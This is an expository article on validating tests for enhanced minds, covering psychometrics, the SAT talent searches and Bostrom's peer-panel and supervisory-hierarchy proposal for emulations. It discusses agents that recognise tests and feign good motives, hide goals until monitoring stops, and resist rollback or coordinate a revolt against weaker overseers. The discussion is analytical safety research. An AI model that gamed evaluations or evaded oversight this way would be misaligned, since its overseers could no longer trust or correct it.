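# Testing Enhanced Minds Beyond the Range in Which the Tests Were Validated

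## What it means to validate a test, and why the range matters

An enhanced mind is an agent whose cognitive ability someone has deliberately raised above that of earlier agents of its kind. Its makers will usually test it to learn what it can do and what it is disposed to do. But they can validate a test only on agents that already exist, by comparing the scores with how those agents perform elsewhere. The enhanced mind is more capable than any of those agents, so the comparisons do not cover it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this problem in 2014 for enhanced software copies of human minds. It also arises for AI systems, since a new generation is often more capable than the systems on which researchers validated its tests.

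A test battery is a set of tests given together to judge an agent's abilities or motives. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, validity is how well the evidence supports what people take a score to show. The most direct evidence comes from comparing scores with a criterion, an independent measure of the thing tested. For a pilots' aptitude test, the criterion might be how well the candidates later fly. The validated range is the range of ability among the agents whose scores someone has checked against a criterion. A test's ceiling is the ability level above which it no longer tells agents apart, because they all get nearly everything right.

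A test's ceiling can be higher than the top of its validated range. The test may contain questions hard enough to separate agents far more able than anyone who has taken it. Two such agents would get different scores, but nobody would know what the difference meant.

Besides a criterion, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on tests of AI agents, lists other evidence that a test is valid. This includes content validity, which means that the tasks cover the whole of the ability being tested, and a pattern of high correlations with related measures and low correlations with unrelated ones. Testers can gather both kinds of evidence without waiting to see what becomes of the agents they test, but neither kind shows what a score predicts.

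### From a score to a decision

Strictly, testers validate a particular use of a test's scores, and the same test may serve one use well and another badly. The psychologist Benbow (1992) studied the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a way to identify mathematically gifted 12- and 13-year-olds and predict their achievement over ten years. Benbow treated this as a separate question from the exam's value for college admissions, although the test items are the same.

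Michael Kane, a psychometrician, described the route from a test to a decision as a chain of four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, calls them scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. When a school-leaver sits an entrance exam, scoring turns the marks on the answer sheet into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the candidate would do on any similar set of questions. Extrapolation treats it as a sign of how the candidate performs in the real world, for instance in a college course. The last inference, implications, is the decision to offer or refuse a place.

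Each inference needs its own evidence. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the same framework, gives examples. Evidence for scoring includes the care taken in wording the questions and training the raters. Evidence for generalisation includes how widely the questions sample the subject and how well the raters agree.

If the candidate is an enhanced agent, the testers can still check scoring on the agent itself by having two graders mark the same answers, and generalisation by giving it a second set of questions of the same kind. They can't check extrapolation in this way, because that requires a criterion, some record of what agents with such scores go on to do, and only weaker agents have a record. If the testers plotted score against later performance for a thousand existing agents and the points lay along a straight line, the line could continue beyond the last point,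 flatten, or turn down, and the points would fit all three possibilities equally well. A larger sample from the same range would give a more precise line within that range, but it wouldn't show what happens beyond it.

That doubt carries over to the decision, however good the earlier steps were. Caban's rule of thumb is that the fractions of valid signal kept at each stage multiply. If a testing pipeline keeps 70% of the signal when someone generates the tasks, 80% when software simulates the users and 75% when a grader marks the result, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic bound, not a theorem, and the three stages are not Kane's four. But the arithmetic explains why a battery with excellent scoring can be nearly worthless for a decision if extrapolation keeps almost none of the signal.

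### Twelve-year-olds and the SAT

In one well-documented case, psychologists gave a test to people well outside the group it was made for, and it worked. The College Board designed the SAT for college applicants aged about 17. In 1971 Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University, and the study's researchers gave the SAT to children under 13. At the time, the exam had a mathematical and a verbal part, each with a top score of 800.

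The study's talent searches gave the harder exam to children who had scored in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests, because those tests had a ceiling. Psychologists call this above-level testing. A 12-year-old in the top 1% gets nearly everything right on a test for 12-year-olds, and so does one in the top hundredth of that 1%, though the two may be very far apart in ability. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, notes that the top 1% begins at an IQ of about 137 and extends beyond 200, which is more than a third of the whole range.

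The SAT spread out the scores of the children in the talent searches. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) reports that they averaged about 430 in mathematics and 370 in the verbal part, with a distribution much like that of high school seniors. The study formed its most able group from children in the 1980 to 1983 searches who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part. About one child in 10,000 reaches either mark before 13. Lubinski and colleagues followed 320 of these children and had results for 108 of them on a separate test of abstract reasoning, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. At an average age of about 13, these 108 averaged 29.0, against 21.7 for a sample of 261 undergraduates.

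The criterion for the single exam they sat at age 12 was what they later did with their lives. At 23, 93% had a bachelor's degree and 12% had a doctorate. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) surveyed 380 members of the same group at an average age of 33.6 and compared them with 586 people who had been graduate students in leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. More than half of the group had earned doctorates, compared with about 1% of the general population. They held tenure-track posts at the top 50 universities about as often as the former graduate students did. A smaller share held at least one patent (14.5%, against 26.6%), but this was still far above the roughly 1% of American adults who do.

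A comparison with the general public is rather easy to pass, however, because any sensible test would identify children who do better than average. A stronger check is whether score differences among the very able predicted anything. Park followed 2,409 participants from the top 1% for at least 25 years and sorted them by what they had achieved. Their average scores before age 13 were as follows.

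| Later achievement | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's as highest degree, science and engineering | 575 | 450 |
| Doctorate, science and engineering | 642 | 499 |
| Tenure-track post in science and engineering, university outside the top 50 | 659 | 478 |
| Tenure-track post in science and engineering, top-50 university | 697 | 534 |
| Doctorate, humanities | 553 | 572 |
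| Novel, non-fiction book or other literary publication | 561 | 567 |

The mathematics score rises with achievement in the sciences, and the balance between the two scores varies with the field. Some groups are small (the top-50 science row has 18 people), and their scores overlap considerably. Other follow-ups are consistent with this. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) reports that 4.1% of 1,650 people from the top 1% had tenure at a major research university after four decades. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) gives a figure of 7.5% for the top 1 in 10,000 after only three decades.

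The tests predicted later creative work, but only loosely. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants whom researchers tested at 13 and followed up at 48. By then, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in which kind of creative work these people had produced, and adding a test of spatial ability raised that to 18%. That is impressive over 35 years, but other factors accounted for most of the variation.

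The case is also flawed as a test of prediction. Of the 320 children in the most able group, 95% went on to some form of accelerated schooling, such as taking college courses early or skipping a grade. Good scores may have helped them get these opportunities, which may explain part of the scores' apparent success at prediction. Lubinski and Benbow report that precocious children who had more acceleration later produced more creative work than their intellectual peers who had less. But they also report that higher scorers within the top 1% keep their advantage when researchers control for level of education and the standing of the university. So the scores had some predictive value of their own, though we can't tell exactly how much from these data.

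The SAT worked for these children because, although they were younger than the students it was written for, their ability was well within the range it measured. A score of 700 was extraordinary for a 12-year-old but familiar among college applicants, and admissions offices and researchers had long experience of what 17-year-olds with that score could do. It was still uncertain whether the score meant the same thing in a child, but researchers could check by comparing the children with older students. *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups* (2016) reports two such comparisons between gifted middle school students and the older students for whom the tests were written. In one, questions that were hard for the older group were mostly hard for the younger group too. In the other, high school students of similar ability answered the SAT's mathematics questions faster and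 knew more of the material, but overall the questions worked similarly in both groups.

When the first enhanced agents are tested, nobody will have observed how a population at their level scored and what its members went on to do. This problem begins to appear with the SAT, where Park found two participants who had reached the maximum score of 800 by the age of 12. Examiners can give such a child a harder test that has been validated on graduate students. But validated tests extend only as far as the ablest agents anyone has studied, and enhanced agents start at that limit.

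Validation also takes time. The psychologists waited between 10 and about 40 years for their criterion, but nobody needed the results to decide whether to let the children become more intelligent.

### How a test fails above its range

The simplest failure is the ceiling, and a standard model of test-taking shows how it comes about. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, set the model out under its usual name, item response theory. In its plainest version an agent has an ability θ, a question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

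P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

On a test of 50 equally difficult questions, an agent whose ability equals that difficulty has an even chance on each and should get 25 right. An agent two units abler should get about 44, so the test separates these two well. Agents five and seven units above the questions' difficulty should get 49.7 and 49.95. They also differ by two units of ability, but their expected scores differ by only about a third of a question, which luck can easily outweigh. When able people bunch at the top like this, their scores can no longer correlate with anything they do later, and an observer may conclude that ability itself has stopped mattering. Park describes science and engineering professors whose applicants all score in the top 700s on SAT mathematics, and who say that those scores mean little.

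A ceiling is at least easy to see. If every agent in a new generation scores 98% or more, the testers know they need harder questions.

A test can also begin to measure something else when it is given to a new group. A test has measurement invariance across two groups when people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A problem about mortgage payments may lack this property, because it tests reasoning in adults, who know what a mortgage is, and general knowledge in children. The same can happen with a planning problem that every human candidate has to think through. An enhanced agent with a vast memory may simply recall a case just like it. Testers who then take its high score as evidence of planning ability will be wrong about how the agent handles a problem unlike any it remembers.

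Some AI benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, already behave differently from one generation of models to the next. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 benchmark scores from 782 models into a single scale of capability to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Ten benchmarks linked older models to newer ones. Zhu could run one check of invariance on nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different periods. This pattern is consistent with contamination, in which questions or answers end up in the newer models' training data. When Zhu dropped the six, the ranking of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 or 0.51 under two of three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third,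 it shrank by 0.17, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

A damaged scale can rank agents correctly but misstate the distances between them. Anyone enhancing a mind in steps needs those distances to tell a small step from a large one. Zhu, who organises the audit around Kane's chain, classes this as a scoring failure. A change in the kind of agent can therefore damage links that come before extrapolation. Testers at least have a chance of noticing damage to those earlier links, whereas they cannot check extrapolation without a criterion from stronger agents.

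The remaining failure can occur even when the questions are sound. The agent works out what the examiner wants and supplies it. This can start with evaluation awareness, which is researchers' term for an AI model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. An agent may also correctly guess which answers will please the examiner without considering whether it is being tested. In either case, the score no longer depends on the trait the examiner meant to measure.

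### Ability and motive

How much damage this does depends on what the test is for. An ability test measures what an agent can do, while a motivation test measures what it is disposed to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluations of the first kind as concerned with what AI systems can and cannot do, and lists deception among the capabilities people test. The results of the two kinds of test can differ, since a system might be able to deceive its owner but not be disposed to, or be disposed to but unable.

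Knowing what the examiner hopes to see helps an agent little on an ability test, because someone who cannot prove a theorem still cannot prove it after learning that a proof is wanted. An agent can perform below its ability, which is a concern for testers who want to know whether it is dangerous. It can also pass a badly built test without the ability being tested. Caban cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. But if the task is sound and the answer has not leaked, success shows that the agent had at least the ability the task requires.

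A motivation test provides no such lower bound, because an agent only needs to know the wanted answer to give it. If asked whether it would return money that nobody would miss, an honest agent says yes, and so does a dishonest agent that recognizes the purpose of the question.

A validated test can stop being informative when the agents taking it are enhanced, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy existing agents pass the test, and 20% of untrustworthy ones do. If the testers initially think an agent is as likely to be trustworthy as not, a pass should raise their confidence that it is trustworthy from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. Now suppose the agents are enhanced, and the untrustworthy ones become good enough at reading the test that 90% of them pass too. A pass should then leave the testers' confidence at 50%, but if they rely on their records,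 which all come from weaker agents, they will still put it at 82%.

A longer test would not help. The oldest model in psychometrics, as Jo and Wilson set it out, treats a score as the true value plus an error that averages zero and has no correlation with the true value. Under those assumptions, more questions bring the average closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson consider this roughly reasonable for people and argue that AI systems break it, since wording, settings and surrounding context push their scores systematically to one side. In a motivation test of an agent that can read the examiner, the push comes from the agent's own ability:

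score = motive + g(ability) + random error,

where g is whatever the agent gains by seeing what the examiner wants. Among the agents in the validated range g may be close to zero, and then the test agrees nicely with its criterion. Above the range g grows. Extra questions wear down the random error and do nothing to g.

Motivation tests can still work outside the range they were made for, as the study of gifted children shows. Its researchers also gave participants the Study of Values, a questionnaire about what people care for. Lubinski and Benbow report that 13-year-olds' answers, added to their SAT scores, predicted what kind of degree they would take ten years later better than the SAT alone. The two measures together also helped to distinguish the fields in which some of them became eminent 35 years later. So the questionnaire, like the SAT, was made for older people but remained predictive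 in younger ones. But the children had little reason to shade their answers, because nobody was going to restrict them or give them more freedom based on their values. An agent whose next enhancement depends on its answers does have a reason to shade them, and the more able it is, the better it will understand that.

A criterion is also harder to find for tests of motive than for tests of ability. Researchers can check a test of ability against degrees, patents and professorships, which are public and which people do not earn by accident. They would have to check a test of motive against how an agent behaves when it could benefit from doing harm and thinks it would get away with it. Such occasions may be rare, and a capable agent with bad motives has reason not to exploit the early ones.

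## Bostrom's proposal: enhance copied minds in small steps and let their peers test them

Tests of motive need examiners who can recognise a change for the worse. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) proposes using agents who matched the enhanced agent before its enhancement and have not had that enhancement themselves. The proposal is on pages 202 to 206 of the first edition, under the heading "Institution design", in a chapter on how to give acceptable goals to a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field.

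The agents in Bostrom's proposal are emulations, software copies of particular human brains that think and behave as those people would. Nobody has made one yet. They appeal to Bostrom because they would start with human motives. Engineers who build an AI from scratch have to give it goals, and Bostrom reviews the methods for doing this and finds none ready to use. An emulation of a kind and level-headed person would already have that person's character, and the engineers' task would be to make it more intelligent without spoiling that character, a failure Bostrom calls "corruption".

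Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines engineers altering an emulation's software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, warns that the brains "can become inhuman fast" once someone starts editing them.

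### The review panel

A group's conduct depends on how its members are organised as well as on what they want. A dictatorship may act as if it had the dictator's will, and a democracy as if it had something like the average of its citizens' wills. Bostrom adds that a totalitarian state could in theory survive even if all its citizens hated it, as long as it kept them from coordinating a revolt. If organisation can make a group behave worse than its members would like, it might also keep a group behaving well when a few members develop bad motives. Bostrom therefore imagines a project that runs many emulations as parts of a single system.

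In the procedure on page 203, the project first gives each new enhancement to a small subset of the emulations. A panel of emulations without the enhancement then studies its effects. If the panel concludes that the enhancement does not corrupt its recipients, the project gives it to the rest. If the panel finds corruption, the affected emulations get no further enhancements and take no part in important decisions, at least until the system is advanced enough to take them back safely. A note on page 294 lists other options, such as deleting them, pausing them or resetting them to an earlier state.

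By then the corrupted emulations may be cleverer than the panel. Bostrom hopes that their small number and the institution around them will stop them from seizing power or spreading their corruption.

The panel only has to decide whether an enhanced emulation still wants what it wanted before, not whether it is good in some absolute sense. The panel's own members supply the standard of comparison, which examiners of an unfamiliar AI would lack. Even so, a change of motive can be hard to tell from a gain in ability. Suppose an enhanced emulation recommends a plan that its old colleagues think reckless. If they cannot follow its argument for the plan, they will not know whether it understands something they don't or has stopped caring about the people who would suffer if the plan failed.

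In other ways emulations would be much easier to examine than people. Shulman's paper, which is mainly about groups of copied emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, also describes how to establish an emulation's loyalties. Examiners could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and watch the software as it runs. Salamon points out that they could test the same emulation repeatedly, starting it from the beginning each time. A human official who has turned down one fake bribe will be on guard against the next, but examiners could offer a bribe to a thousand copies of an emulation, each in a slightly different setting, and none would have seen the offer before.

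In Shulman's scheme, the test results also apply to the copy that does the job, because it is identical to the copies that passed. The members of the group consent to deletion after a limited time, before experience can change their values. Enhancement removes this advantage, because all the panel's records of how such behaviour turns out later come from unenhanced emulations.

### Small steps, long tests and a race

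Bostrom notes in the same passage that the accuracy of the tests limits how much safety the institution can provide, and that the test batteries "could only be validated within the pre-existing range of cognitive ability". He suggests reducing this problem by enhancing the minds in small steps and letting each test run for a long time.

A small step keeps the new agents close to the ones on whom the testers validated the battery, so the testers extrapolate only a little. It can also extend the validated range. Once the whole population has moved up a step, there are many agents at the new level, and the testers can check their test scores against their conduct. But the agents need time to behave well or badly first. If the project takes the next step a week later, the testers have almost no record to compare the scores with, and the validated range barely grows, however small the steps are.

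A long test also gives a rare fault time to appear. The rarer the fault, the longer the test must run, and engineers who certify flight-control software have had to calculate how long.

Both precautions add cost and delay, and Bostrom notes that they could put a careful project at a disadvantage in a race. In one scenario Shulman had described, emulations compete for work, and a group that falls behind may be unable to pay for its hardware. Competition could then force everyone to adopt an alteration that raises productivity, even if it also raises the risk of insanity or changed values. The size of the disadvantage depends on who is ahead and by how much, which is a question for formal models of racing.

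Some risk would remain even if the project had unlimited time. Bostrom worries about subtle flaws that gradually corrupt the system's goals and become visible only when it reaches superintelligence. A flaw could stay hidden because it doesn't affect behavior at lower levels of intelligence. An emulation that has lost a little of its concern for strangers will still treat them fairly while it needs their cooperation, which may be until it is far more powerful than they are. Corruption could also build up through changes too small to notice individually. If every enhancement weakens some value by 3%, and a panel can detect only a change of 5% or more, ten enhancements will remove about a quarter of it without any panel finding a fault.

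### How small should the steps be?

Bostrom gives no figures for the benefit of small steps. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

Suppose a project wants a total gain in ability G and divides it into n equal steps, each of size G/n. A step goes wrong if the enhancement corrupts the emulations and the panel fails to notice. A larger step is more likely to corrupt. It also takes the emulations further from the validated range, so the panel is more likely to miss the corruption. If each of these two probabilities is proportional to the size of the step, the chance that both things happen is proportional to the square of its size, or k(G/n)², where k is a constant. Each step also carries a small fixed risk e, whatever its size, since engineers may make a mistake in any operation on a mind. While the risks are small,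 we can add them up over the n steps:

total risk ≈ n × [e + k(G/n)²] = ne + kG²/n.

As the number of steps increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. If G is 10 units of ability, k and e are both 0.002, and each test takes six months, the results are as follows.

| Number of steps | Fixed risk | Risk due to step size | Total risk | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 20% | 20.2% | 6 months |
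| 2 | 0.4% | 10% | 10.4% | 1 year |
| 5 | 1% | 4% | 5% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 5 years |
| 20 | 4% | 1% | 5% | 10 years |

The total risk is lowest when n = G√(k/e), which here is ten steps. Beyond that, each extra step adds more risk by operating on the minds again than it removes by making each change smaller. Going from one step to five takes two more years and cuts the risk by about 15 percentage points, while going from five to ten takes another two and a half years and cuts it by one point. A project with a rival close behind might sensibly use five steps.

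The advantage of small steps depends on the assumption that risk grows with the square of the step size. If the risk were instead proportional to step size, at 2% per unit, one step of ten units would carry a risk of 20%, and ten steps of one unit would carry 2% each, which adds up to the same 20%. Splitting the enhancement would then gain nothing, and the fixed risk of each step would make it slightly worse. This would happen if the panel missed the same fraction of corrupted emulations however small the step, for instance because an emulation could hide its corruption from its peers without being any cleverer than they are. Bostrom's first precaution therefore works to the extent that a small capability gap makes corruption easier to detect, or that small changes are disproportionately unlikely to cause corruption. Nobody can measure either effect without emulations to enhance.

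The five years of testing in the table might take much less time, because emulations could run faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, the testing would take about 18 days. Salamon gives the example of the atomic bomb, which by her figures the United States developed with a four-year lead. With a similar lead and emulations running a thousand times faster than people, a project would have the equivalent of four thousand years to design its safety measures.

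That holds only for tests conducted entirely among fast emulations. People would have to supervise any emulations they did not yet trust, and would do so at human speed. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, says that supervision to prevent escape or sabotage would create bottlenecks and limit how much the emulations could do, but still expects large gains in the speed of research. Speed also does not help a project against a rival whose emulations run just as fast. If the rival skips the tests, it can use those 18 days for the equivalent of five years of further development.

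### Examiners who stay as they were

To catch gradual corruption, Bostrom would keep testing emulations over many enhancement steps. After an emulation had passed its first examination and been enhanced several more times, a panel of its original, unmodified peers would continue to review it, and the project could still revert it to an earlier saved state.

An original panel can notice a change that a series of updated panels would miss. In the example of the value that weakens by 3% at a time, each updated panel compares the new emulations with itself, and its own attachment to the value has already weakened. The original panel compares them with the starting point, and by the tenth step the difference is about a quarter, well above the smallest difference it can detect.

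But the original panel falls further behind with every step, and a small change to the illustration shows what that costs. So far, each panel has been one step below the emulations it examines. If the original emulations do all the examining, they are one step behind at the first enhancement, two at the second and ten at the tenth, and their chance of missing corruption grows in proportion. The total risk becomes

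ne + kG²(n + 1)/(2n).

With the same numbers, ten steps now carry a risk of 13%, compared with 4% when the panel moves up with the population. The total risk never falls below 10%, however many steps the project takes. An original panel keeps its standards but gradually loses its ability to understand the emulations it examines, while a panel one step behind can understand them but may have absorbed their faults. Bostrom's scheme uses both, which seems right, though he does not say what should happen when they disagree.

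Both kinds of panel need a sound starting population. Bostrom starts from "well-motivated" emulations, but in a 2012 talk Shulman gave reasons to doubt that these would come first. Incremental progress might produce useful but unstable emulations before it produces faithful copies of people chosen for their stability and ethics. The early ones might loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had altered bit by bit to improve their performance. A business or state that waited for better ones would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage. If unstable emulations did come first, the unmodified peers would be unreliable judges, and reverting an emulation to its original state would not make it trustworthy.

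### Weaker agents in charge of stronger ones

An emulation of human intelligence can plan, and Bostrom points out that it might conceal some of its goals while it was being monitored. If the test period has an end date, the emulation can wait until then to act on them, so he says testing should ideally never stop. He suggests a hierarchy in which emulations at each level of ability monitor those at a somewhat higher level. The system's human owner has the most power despite being the least able. Bostrom compares this person to a demented king, whose incompetent court oversees a mediocre administration that governs a capable people.

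Permanent monitoring removes the end date, but good behaviour under constant watch reveals little about motives. Bostrom suggests that supervisors might also be able to eavesdrop on a subordinate's inner monologue. This would get round a false show of good behaviour if the supervisor could interpret the thoughts of an abler mind. Supervisors could also place the subordinate in a realistic simulation, offer it a part in a conspiracy, or let it think that nobody was looking and see whether it slacked. The simulation works only if the subordinate believes it, and a more intelligent subordinate may be harder to convince.

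The idea of such a chain is older than Bostrom's book. *Chaining God* (Armstrong 2008), which summarises a paper that Bostrom dates to 2007, describes a self-improving AI far more intelligent than any human. At each step, the AI itself and a chain of gradually weaker intelligences, reaching down to people, would check whether it was trustworthy. The AI would work out what various moral systems would lead to, and people would say whether they found the results acceptable. Armstrong thinks this division of labour suits people because they are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging those consequences once they see them.

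*AGI Chaining*, a wiki entry on the proposal by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists the ways Armstrong considered that the chain could fail. People should collect what diagnostic information they can and start again from scratch if any AI in the chain reports that it or another is untrustworthy, or if the chain passes its checks and then acts badly. If the chain refuses to let them shut it down and can stop them from doing so, they can only negotiate. If a link breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed". The risk of an unnoticed break can be substantial in a long chain. If each of ten links has an independent 1% chance of breaking unnoticed, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

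Armstrong's chain is slow, as Bostrom's small steps are. Each AI can surpass its creator only to the extent that its creator can still understand it, supervision at every level slows development, and each restart has to begin with an AI simple enough for people to understand. The AI at some level may eventually report that the chain is slowing it too much for any further progress. People would then have to accept that limit or an AI they could not trust.

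### What the supervisors would cost

In Bostrom's version of the hierarchy, on page 204, there is one police agent for every two workers, one special-police agent for every two police agents, and so on upwards. A project with 1,024 workers would need 512 police and 256 special police, and would end with a single agent at the top. That makes 1,023 overseers altogether, one fewer than the number of workers. If the workers cost 1 unit of computing power and every agent costs the same to run, the overseers cost

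S = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ...

Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 1/2, and S = 1. The overseers never use more computing power than the workers, however many layers there are, which is why Bostrom puts the extra computing power at no more than 100%.

If each layer is a fraction r of the size of the one it oversees, the extra computing power approaches a limit of r/(1 − r) as layers are added. One overseer for every ten subordinates adds about 11%, and two for every three add 200%. Bostrom notes that the increase is smaller if the less intelligent overseers need less computing power each. If every layer has half as many agents as the layer it oversees, and each agent needs 80% as much computing power, the total increase is about 67%.

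In a note, Bostrom leaves open how many levels down a supervisor has to look. To know that her subordinates are doing their jobs, she may have to check on the agents they supervise, and perhaps on the level below them. If each supervisor has two subordinates, she would watch six agents instead of two, or 14 with the third level. If watching more agents takes more supervisors, the bound of 100% no longer holds.

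Bostrom thinks a project without close competition could afford the computing. The supervisory system also takes time to create and test, but a rich project could do this work while developing the machine intelligence itself. He thinks the extra work might be too much for a small project or one in a close race. The calculation also leaves out the wait at each enhancement step, which more computing power shortens only if the tests can run faster.

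### Would the strong obey the weak?

Bostrom asks what would happen if the people in charge discovered that most of the superintelligent agents were corrupt and tried to undo many of their enhancements. The agents would have strong reasons to resist and would be far cleverer than the people in charge. He admits that such an arrangement would probably not survive in a human society. The most capable people do not always rise to power, but a much larger gap in ability can decide who rules, as it does between humans and chimpanzees.

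Bostrom thinks software might be different, because a supervisor could have advantages that no dictator has had. She could record everything her subordinates say and do while staying hidden from them except for the orders she sent. She could instantly pause, delete, reward or punish them, restore them to an earlier state, and perhaps manipulate their emotions directly. If another supervisor watched her in the same way, the hierarchy might be stable even if each level were somewhat less intelligent than the one it oversaw. He also warns that power might corrupt whoever ruled such a hierarchy. The review panel would not detect that, because it looks for the effects of enhancement.

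The institution is meant to make up for tests that nobody has validated at the new level of ability, but nobody has validated the institution at that level either. Bostrom observes that social scientists cannot reliably predict revolutions among ordinary people, despite having plenty of data on them, and that they have no data on cognitively enhanced ones. A project could stage revolts among its present emulations to see whether the supervisors kept control, but it would then have to extrapolate the result to more capable emulations.

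### Artificial agents

The scheme could also use artificial agents instead of emulations, and Bostrom sees arguments for and against this. Artificial agents might have simpler designs and explicit goals, which would make them more predictable than people. Like emulations, they would start without power, and a project could copy them at will. But they might lack the traits that help us predict one another, such as fear, pride, remorse, attachment to friends, and body language that reveals intentions. They might take gambles that people would refuse. Highly intelligent agents might coordinate a revolt without communicating, if each worked out what the others would do.

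The greatest threat to a plan of small steps is that an artificial agent could make a big leap in ability after a seemingly small change to its design. The engineers cannot control how much abler the agent becomes just by limiting how much of the program they alter. In the illustration above, a step of one unit carries a risk of 0.4%. If the engineers plan such a step and the agent gains five units, the risk is 5.2%, and the panel discovers the size of the gap only when it begins the examination, if at all. Emulations might also leap, but Bostrom mentions the danger only for artificial agents.

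Another initial advantage of emulations, which Salamon notes in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, is that people could apply existing knowledge of human psychology to them. A project could decide in advance whom to copy and design institutions that made cooperation in each emulation's own interest. Because this knowledge comes from unenhanced people, it is most reliable for the first emulations and becomes less reliable with each enhancement.

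Bostrom reaches no firm conclusion about which kind of agent would suit the scheme better, or how promising it is with either. He thinks it might also do harm, because an institution has more parts than a single agent and so can fail in more ways. In a note, he considers whether a single artificial system could weigh several perspectives without containing separate agents. Such a system might gain some of the same benefits, but he thinks it could have difficulty observing the effects of a change in itself and then undoing the change if its earlier self would have disapproved.

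### Testing minds that may matter

Emulations might be able to suffer, and they might have the same moral standing as people. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for wrongs done to minds inside a computer, and says that the institution as he first describes it sounds like a North Korean labour camp. He proposes that, at a minimum, the project use only volunteers and let them withdraw at any time. It could store those who withdrew and commit to restarting them in much better conditions once the dangerous period was over. Those who stayed would have comfortable virtual surroundings and ample time for sleep and recreation. In a note, he adds that the project must offer this choice in good faith, so it must not give emulations an artificial fear of being halted to keep them from asking to leave.

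These protections cost money, and Bostrom expects that a project under heavy competition could not afford them unless its rivals had to pay for them too. On page 201 he warns that regulation or scruples could hold back research on the motives of emulations in particular, so engineers might raise emulations to dangerous levels of intelligence before anyone had done enough work to test or adjust their goals. Less scrupulous teams and countries might also take the lead. Working on other kinds of artificial mind instead may not avoid the moral problem, since people would find it harder to recognise that alien minds deserved protection and might mistreat a great many of them without knowing it.

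The best tests of motive would be the hardest to reconcile with these protections. If a thousand copies each face a staged temptation, someone must then delete them, pause them or pay to keep them running. Shulman proposes copying people who would not object to being deleted. Some would accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier might, and others because they regard a surviving copy as themselves. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. So there might be volunteers, but they would have unusual attitudes to their own survival, and a project that selected for those attitudes would have less room to select for good judgement or kindness. Informed consent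 would also weaken the tests, because a volunteer who had agreed to staged temptations would know that any temptation she met might be staged.

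## How long a test must run: the case of flight-control software

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type. Engineers translate this into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one failure in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) notes that American and European rules still contain the 10⁻⁹ figure.

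The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the many critical systems on board.

In a fly-by-wire airliner, one of those systems is the software that turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Because software does not wear out, its faults are there from the first day, and it fails when a flight produces a combination of inputs that triggers one. An enhanced mind whose motives had gone slightly wrong could fail in much the same way, behaving well until it met circumstances in which the flaw mattered. Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement,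 and two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued the same thing in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and that each hour is an independent trial with the same probability of failure, p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find a 95% upper bound on p, testers look for the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

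e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if a system runs for a thousand hours without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3% per hour. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

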